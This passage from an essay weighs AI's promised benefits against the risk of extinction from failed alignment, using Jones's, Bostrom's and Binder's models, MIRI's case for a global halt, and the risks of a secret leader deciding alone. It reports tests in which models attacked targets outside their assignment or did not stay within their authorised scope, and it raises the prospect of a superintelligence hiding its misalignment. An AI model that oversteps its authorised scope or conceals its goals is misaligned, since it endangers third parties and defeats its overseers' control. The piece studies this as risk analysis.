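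A secret project could afford to attempt many mathematical problems. If all 4,000 of OpenAI's attempts had cost $1,000 each, the top of Leech and colleagues' range, the total would have been $4 million. In September, OpenAI said it had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but did not say which, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A government that found a way to break its rivals' encryption would not announce even that much.

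Physical work attracts attention much sooner. Anthropic set up its biology laboratory quietly, but Reuters reported its existence days before the company announced the enzymes, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A company with a hidden system could pass a new drug to an ordinary manufacturer and let the manufacturer take the credit. Observers would attribute one such drug to luck, but twenty in two years would make them suspicious.

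The holder of a secret lead would therefore probably be able to break into networks well before it had cures or new industries, and it could do so without revealing itself. To get most of the benefits that MacAskill, Moorhouse and Amodei describe, it would have to deal with hospitals, suppliers and customers. A holder that mainly wanted to cure diseases or make money would have a reason to reveal itself, while one that mainly wanted power could stay hidden for longer.

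Scientists may also become more secretive. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), warns that a mere rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising ideas. That would slow the science that AI is supposed to accelerate. It would also make covert projects harder to spot, because a silence like the one Flyorov noticed in 1942 would be even weaker evidence of one.

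## How is that promise weighed against failed alignment?

An AI system that could cure most diseases might also kill everyone if its makers failed to align it. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Scholars have calculated how much of this risk the benefits would justify, and their answers range from practically zero to 97 percent. They disagree about whose lives count, how much a richer or longer life is worth, and whether the alternative to building superintelligence now is to build it later or never. They seldom dispute one another's arithmetic.

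### Growth against a yearly risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones offers the simplest calculation. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a chance δ each year of killing everyone. If society uses it for T years and survives, each person consumes c₀e^(gT) from then on. The chance of surviving is e^(−δT), so expected welfare is proportional to

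e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the welfare a person gets from consuming c, and death counts as zero. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

v(c) < g/δ.

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is now about 6. He then considers two yearly extinction risks from AI, both of which he says he made up. If AI raises growth to 10 percent a year and the risk is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, and society should keep using the AI until v reaches 10. If the risk is 2 percent, g/δ is 5, which is below v, and society should not use the AI at all.

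People value their lives more as they get richer, so v does rise, but how fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists describe that loss with a number, γ. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people would be 55 times as rich, and accept a 33 percent chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds only half as much welfare as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer, having accepted a 4 percent chance. Economists have little evidence about which value of γ is right here, because nobody has had to choose between extinction and becoming 55 times as rich.

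Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble at the start. If γ is 2, current welfare is 6 on a scale that reaches only 7 with infinite consumption. A person choosing between today's consumption forever and infinite consumption would accept a risk of one in seven (14 percent). But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would eventually provide about half of that gain, so the acceptable risk falls to 7 percent. If AI only raises growth to 10 percent, the acceptable risk is 4.9 percent.

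Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. If the same AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. This is because extra years of life do not lose value in the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year, which makes 100 years of life expectancy worth 50 years today and 200 years worth 67. That gain alone would justify a risk of about 25 percent. In this model, then, the best argument for taking a large risk is that AI could extend lives, and the argument weakens if AI is much better at mathematics than at medicine.

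The gamble also assumes that a society that refuses it never gets the longer lives. Jones acknowledges that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to decisions about pausing. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code and said that, with the error corrected, pausing is the better choice under some assumptions.

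### Everyone who might ever live

Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He notes that many people disagree. One reason to disagree is that extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that very advanced technology could let an enormous number of future people live happily across the reachable universe, so every year of delay in developing it wastes a huge number of possible lives. It still concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. If people could flourish for a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose one hundred-millionth of that future, so it would be worthwhile if it cut existential risk by more than one in 100 million. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 10 million years.

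The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist, though Bostrom thought that utilitarians who count only existing people should still accept a modified version. The conclusion also depends on the delay being fairly safe, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime.

Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else ends civilisation first. If other threats have a 0.1 percent chance of ending civilisation each year, and safety research cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year, waiting makes sense until the launch risk falls to about 1 percent. At that point, another year of research would remove only as much risk as the year of waiting would add. If the other threats posed a 0.5 percent risk each year, it would make sense to launch once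 the launch risk fell to about 4.5 percent. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

### The people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what follows if only existing people count. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a well-aligned superintelligence might save most of them.

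Suppose people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 more. A launch with a risk x of killing everyone then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent. These are break-even points for a choice between launching now and never launching, and Bostrom goes on to ask how long it would be best to wait. The table gives some of his answers for people who value all future years equally.

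| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19 percent, however high it was at first. Another year of research would then remove about two percentage points of risk. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have benefited from launching at once, so the delay would deprive about 2 percent of all people of that benefit, roughly offsetting the reduction in risk.

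Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5 percent is too high for the next few years. He assumes a constant rate that leaves people 40 more years on average, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the launch threshold falls from 19 to about 6 percent, and someone who starts with a 20 percent risk should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The right wait would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

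The top row of the table also depends on valuing the 1,400th year as highly as the next one. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year and safety research makes no progress, Bostrom finds that they should never launch at a risk of 50 percent or more. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, they should launch at 50 percent but not at 80.

Bostrom advises building the system quickly and then deploying it slowly, or "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built the system, because they can then test it directly and use it to help with the research. In one version of his model, a developer that already has the system and faces a 20 percent risk should pause for about 16 months before full deployment.

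*Optimal timing for superintelligence* has angered some people who worry about extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as mostly an argument for acceleration, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader expected people to quote the surgery comparison in favour of speed, although the calculation leaves out almost every moral and practical problem. A reply defended the calculation as one part of a more complicated view. That seems fair, but the calculation leaves out everything that led Bostrom to favour safety so strongly in 2003.

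### The cases for a halt and for speed

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares regard disaster as almost certain and call for a global ban on advanced AI. According to Bostrom, they still seem to want superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to build it safely.

MIRI, where both work, has published more detailed plans. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that researchers barely understand how AI systems work and have no robust way to control them, so loss of control is the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. It proposes a worldwide halt until researchers have good reason to think they can continue safely, which might take decades. Its authors judge the risk of losing control to be low under a halt, medium if states hold one another back by threatening sabotage,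 and high if the United States races or regulates only lightly. They also see a medium risk that a halt would lock the world into a bad political order, and they count slower access to AI's benefits among its drawbacks.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe such a halt, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using current, safe AI. They concede that the political will for this does not yet exist.

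Much of the disagreement with Bostrom is about which numbers to put into the calculation. Even if only existing people count, the best option in his table is to wait more than 15 years when the risk starts at 95 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone who assumes the same rate of progress but thinks the risk is already 5 percent should launch immediately.

The case for speed begins with the deaths that delay would allow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, describe another argument for speed, that alignment research may depend on progress in AI itself. Results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the research. OpenAI planned to build an automated alignment researcher but disbanded the team responsible in 2024. If safety research really did stop whenever AI development stopped, a halt would lead to more deaths without making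 the eventual launch safer.

That is probably too pessimistic. Researchers still understand little about the systems they already have, and they could keep studying them during a halt. The danger of a badly run halt is more serious. Bostrom warns that a ban with an exemption for national security could move the work into military projects, and that a ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

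### What the evidence of 2026 says about the risk

Experts already disagreed about the risk before 2026. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, cited by Rendall and colleagues, the median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good record of predictions, put it at 0.38 percent. Jones's limit of 4.9 percent falls within this range, so the estimates don't settle whether a government should take his gamble.

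Developers now publish their own assessments, with mixed results. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best aligned so far but thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any model it had released. Both can be true, because people give a more capable system harder work and more freedom, and its rare failures can do more damage. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, but that rating measures what the model can do, not whether it follows instructions.

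Tests of whether models follow instructions are less reassuring. The Next Web reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment in 29 percent of runs, compared with 6 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the increase may reflect skill, since a more capable model completes more of the attacks it begins.

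The same month, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised in internal tests. This is good evidence that a leading company has not solved alignment and will sometimes give up a launch for that reason. But a company can still use a shelved model internally.

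This evidence makes it hard to defend a near-zero risk of extinction from a superintelligence built with today's methods. It doesn't establish a probability, though, and it is much weaker support for a figure such as 95 percent. The failures came from systems that people could still switch off, and a superintelligence might be better aligned than those systems or better at hiding that it isn't.

### Spending a lead on safety

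Bostrom considers a pause by the leader one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it needs no treaty or regulator and ends by itself when competitors catch up. He adds that it is currently unclear who is ahead.

Suppose the leader could launch a superintelligence today with a 20 percent risk of disaster, and each year of safety work cuts that risk by a quarter. A less careful rival has a 10 percent chance each year of launching first, and its launch would carry a 40 percent risk. If the leader waits a year, its own risk falls to 15 percent. The total risk is then

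0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 15% = 17.5%,

so waiting is better than launching today. A second year brings the total down to 16.7 percent, but a third would raise it to 17.0 percent. By then the leader's own system is much safer than its rival's, and another year of work would remove less risk than the chance of being overtaken would add.

| Years the leader plans to wait | Rival cannot launch | Rival has a 10% yearly chance | Rival has a 20% yearly chance |
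|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 15% | 17.5% | 20% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 17.0% | 23.8% |

If the rival has a 20 percent chance each year, the first year of waiting leaves the total risk unchanged, and later years increase it.

The leader therefore needs to know how far behind its rival is. Suppose the rival's secret project has stalled and can't launch for three years. If the leader knew this, it could wait and then launch with a risk of 8.4 percent. But if it thought the rival had a 20 percent chance of launching each year, it would see no reason to wait and might launch today with a risk of 20 percent. The rival's secrecy would have more than doubled the risk to everyone, including the rival. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how to measure an American lead as an open research question, so a government could easily have a lead without knowing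 it.

The leader also has to judge how careful its rival is. If the rival's launch carried a 20 percent risk instead of 40, the leader should wait three years even if the rival had a 20 percent chance of launching each year. Sharing safety methods with a rival could therefore give the leader a reason to wait longer. Hostility toward the rival gives it a reason to launch sooner. If the leader considered a rival's successful launch half as bad as a disaster, it would launch immediately even if the rival had only a 10 percent chance of launching each year.

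A leader's secrecy can help, because a rival that does not know it is behind has less reason to hurry. But then only the leader's staff can check whether the risk really is 20 percent, and they may badly want it to be low.

### A bet made for everyone

The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy can refuse the operation, but more than eight billion people could not refuse a superintelligence launched in secret, because they would not know about it.

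Those people would not all make the same choice. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, an American with average consumption should refuse to use the AI, because v is 6 and g/δ is 5. For someone who consumes half as much, v falls to 2.5, so the same gamble is attractive. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A developer's staff tend to be young and well paid, so they might prefer to launch later than a dying patient would.

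They may also have more to gain than anyone else. Someone who expects life to become 10 percent better should accept at most a 9 percent risk of death, while someone who expects it to become ten times better should accept up to 90 percent. The head of a secret project might expect wealth, fame and power over everyone else. Binder finds that selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. Like Stafford and colleagues, he concludes that better safety techniques may not always make a disaster less likely.

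Requiring everyone's consent would rule out nearly every public policy. Governments already impose risks on people who object, by keeping nuclear weapons, for example, and a decision not to launch the AI would also be made on behalf of patients it might have saved. These are reasons to let a legislature or an international body decide after hearing from the people affected, but they don't justify leaving the decision to whoever is ahead.

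Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists calculated whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They correctly concluded that it would not. Yet hardly anyone outside the project knew the question had come up, so nobody else could check the answer or object to the test.

A leader that wanted to ask permission would first have to reveal its lead, which might alarm the rival into working faster. If this raised the rival's yearly chance of launching from 10 to 20 percent, the leader's planned two years of safety work would no longer reduce the risk.
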